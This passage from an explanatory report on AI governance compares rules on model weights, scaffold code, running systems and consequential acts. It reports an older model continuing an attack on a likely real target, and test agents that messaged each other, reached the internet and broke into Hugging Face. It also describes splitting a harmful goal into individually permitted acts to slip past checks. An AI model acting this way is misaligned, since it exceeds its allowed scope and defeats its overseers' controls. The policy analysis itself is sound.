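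This weakness matters especially for agents, because an agent with web search can fetch the missing text during the loop, while a chat user has to find it and paste it in. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on single questions and did not train them to work as agents, so the experiment doesn't show how much the missing knowledge would hinder an agent.

Filtering also works only on subjects that can be recognised in the text. Documents about viruses contain telltale words, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explores removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. But no such words mark the ability to choose a sensible next step, which a model could learn from repair manuals, cookbooks and detective stories. So filtering wouldn't stop a model from working as an agent, though it might keep that agent from becoming an expert on viruses.

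*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) lists two related unsolved problems. The same knowledge can have good and bad uses, and a model may combine harmless pieces of knowledge into a harmful ability. The paper recommends combining controls on the training data, the weights and the surrounding system, because each fails in its own way when used alone.

### Several models used together

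Different models can also supply abilities that the others lack. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a network of weaker agents. In their example, four agents produce a report that none of them could have produced alone. One finds market news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse them, and a fourth directs the work and writes the report.

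A cap on each model would allow all four. Tomašev and colleagues add that such a network could improve suddenly if somebody introduced better software for dividing up the work, without anyone training a new model. They suggest monitoring groups of agents for tasks that no single member can do alone.

The paper reports no experiment to support this hypothesis. The evidence on splitting tasks suggests that the gains are limited, since models share many mistakes and agents lose information when they pass work to each other. But a group of permitted models may still exceed the level the cap was meant to enforce.

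### Why enforcers start with weights

Despite these weaknesses, a rule on weights is easier to enforce than a rule on loops. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, so a regulator could visit all of them. But one programmer can write a loop, as happened with Auto-GPT, and a regulator couldn't visit everyone who might write 100 lines of code.

Training also depends on equipment that few companies make. Aguirre notes that a single firm, ASML, builds the machines needed to produce advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. He proposes that chipmakers build in controls, such as a limit on which other chips each one can connect to, or a licence that expires after a certain amount of computation. A chip's reply time could also show roughly where it is. If its signed reply arrives within a thousandth of a second of a message being sent, the chip is at most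 150 kilometres from the sender, because no signal travels faster than light.

Weights also matter when the surrounding controls fail. Lu and Bengio describe security tests in which Anthropic's models were supposed to attack only simulated targets, but a configuration error had left the test machines connected to the internet. In one incident, an older model continued after identifying its target as probably real, while in another, a newer model stopped after doing so. Two incidents are too few to show that newer models are safer in general, but they show how a model's behaviour can limit the damage from somebody else's mistake.

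### Hosted models and released weights

How much a rule on weights can achieve depends on who holds them. If a company hosts the model on its own servers, it can keep records, block requests, suspend an account or withdraw the model. A single call may reveal little, as Ruth's conference showed, but a host can examine a whole account and act after the model is in use.

Once a developer releases the weights, these options no longer apply to anyone who runs the model privately. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* notes that a downloaded model has no built-in monitoring, and that skilled users can often remove its safety training with moderate effort. The developer also can't recall the copies. An inspection before release is therefore the last one certain to happen, and it has to account for how users might later change the model. The UK AI Security Institute warns that testing only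 a model's inputs and outputs misses the risks from modification, and recommends giving auditors full access so they can test what fine-tuning might produce.

Open models are not far behind hosted ones. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated from earlier studies that the lag was six to twelve months, and researchers still gave that range in March 2026. If the lag is the same for agent work and METR's three-month doubling time for task length still holds, the longest tasks the best open model can handle are between a quarter and a sixteenth as long as those the best hosted model can handle.

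A rule that covers only hosted models might therefore delay a dangerous ability by a year or less. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes stricter conditions for releasing more capable models, and Aguirre also wants strong limits on public release. Such limits would have drawbacks because, as O'Brien and colleagues note, open models make research easier and spread control of AI more widely.

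### Four things a rule can cover

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more basic objection to rules on weights in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that persuades someone to open a harmful link. The email may be ordinary, and the model that writes it has no access to the page behind the link. The model could refuse all such requests only by refusing to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in email scanners, although they admit that these defences place a large burden on everyone else.

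*AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) allows a few exceptions to its claim, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that the best place for a safeguard varies and is sometimes the model. Narayanan and Kapoor also write mainly about misuse, whereas a hidden goal would be a fault in a model's weights and could affect every system that used the model.

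A rule could instead cover the scaffold's code, the running system or the act that has serious consequences.

| What the rule covers | What it catches | What it misses | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Dangerous skill or knowledge in the model itself | New loops, outside tools and combinations of models | The developer, or an inspector with access to the model |
| Scaffold code | Published or commercial agents that lack spending limits, approval steps or records | Private loops, and code that an agent writes while it runs | The supplier, or an auditor who has the code |
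| Running system | Dangerous combinations of model, tools, permissions and supervision | Systems that nobody submits for testing, and later changes | The operator, or a certifier with a working copy |
| Consequential act | Unauthorised payments, prescriptions and other listed acts, whoever requests them | Acts not on the list, and harm made up of permitted acts | The bank, pharmacy or other body that carries out the act |

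A rule on *scaffold code* would apply to the October loop directly. It could require every commercial agent to have a spending limit. But lawmakers would have trouble defining which code it covers, because payroll programs and games also contain loops. Inspectors could read an agent's code without running it, but they might miss how people use it. Martin's program could ask him to approve every order, and he could click "yes" without reading it.

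A rule on the *running system* avoids that problem by testing the whole agent in use. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. Developers can limit a very capable agent's autonomy by making it consult its user before each action, and even a simple calculator program can have a lot of autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. The essay sorts agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

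It proposes certificates that state the most autonomy an agent may have. A government agency or other independent body would test a working copy of the agent and issue the certificate, which would cover only that combination of model, prompts, tools and setting. A new tool could invalidate it, so the October loop would need its own certificate even though the weights had not changed.

The proposed test has a flaw. It starts with no help from a user and adds help until the agent succeeds often enough, then assigns a level based on how much help it needed. A weak agent would fail the first round and might receive a low level, even if it always acts alone.

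Certificates also depend on people submitting their agents, and even an operator with full access can miss a danger. Lu and Bengio report that OpenAI's staff noticed in May 2026 that agents in supposedly separate tests were exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The staff did not recognise the wider risk, and a broad investigation began only on 19 July, after some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

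A rule on the *consequential act* doesn't require anyone to find the agent. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, starts from the way institutions already control powerful people. A pharmacy doesn't examine a doctor's reasoning, but it may need proof of a valid licence before it supplies a controlled drug. He proposes the same for AI agents:

1. The agent tells a control system which act it wants to perform, such as prescribing a drug. The system gives the request a unique number and lists the evidence required.
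2. The agent collects signed statements from independent sources, such as the patient's records, a service that checks for drug interactions and the licensing authority. Each statement includes the request number and an expiry time.
3. The control system checks the signatures and applies fixed rules. It authorises the prescription only if every condition holds, and records the decision.

Whatever the agent plans, it can't forge the sources' statements because it doesn't have their signing keys. Changing the model, rewriting the loop or splitting the task into harmless-looking calls would not remove the need for evidence. The rule also works if a person copies a model's advice by hand, so it doesn't have to distinguish tools from agents.

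Such a check can be simple. In the gym-class incident, if the booking system had checked who owned the reservation, it would have rejected the request whether it came from an agent or a person.

Salfeld-Nebgen has built a demonstration but reports no trial in a hospital or company. He acknowledges several limits. Somebody has to decide in advance which acts need evidence, and the sources of that evidence have to be honest. An agent could also split a harmful goal into individually legitimate acts, such as ordering small amounts of a chemical from 20 suppliers who each see only one order. And every check takes time and money, which is reasonable for a controlled drug but probably not for 16 boxes of tea.
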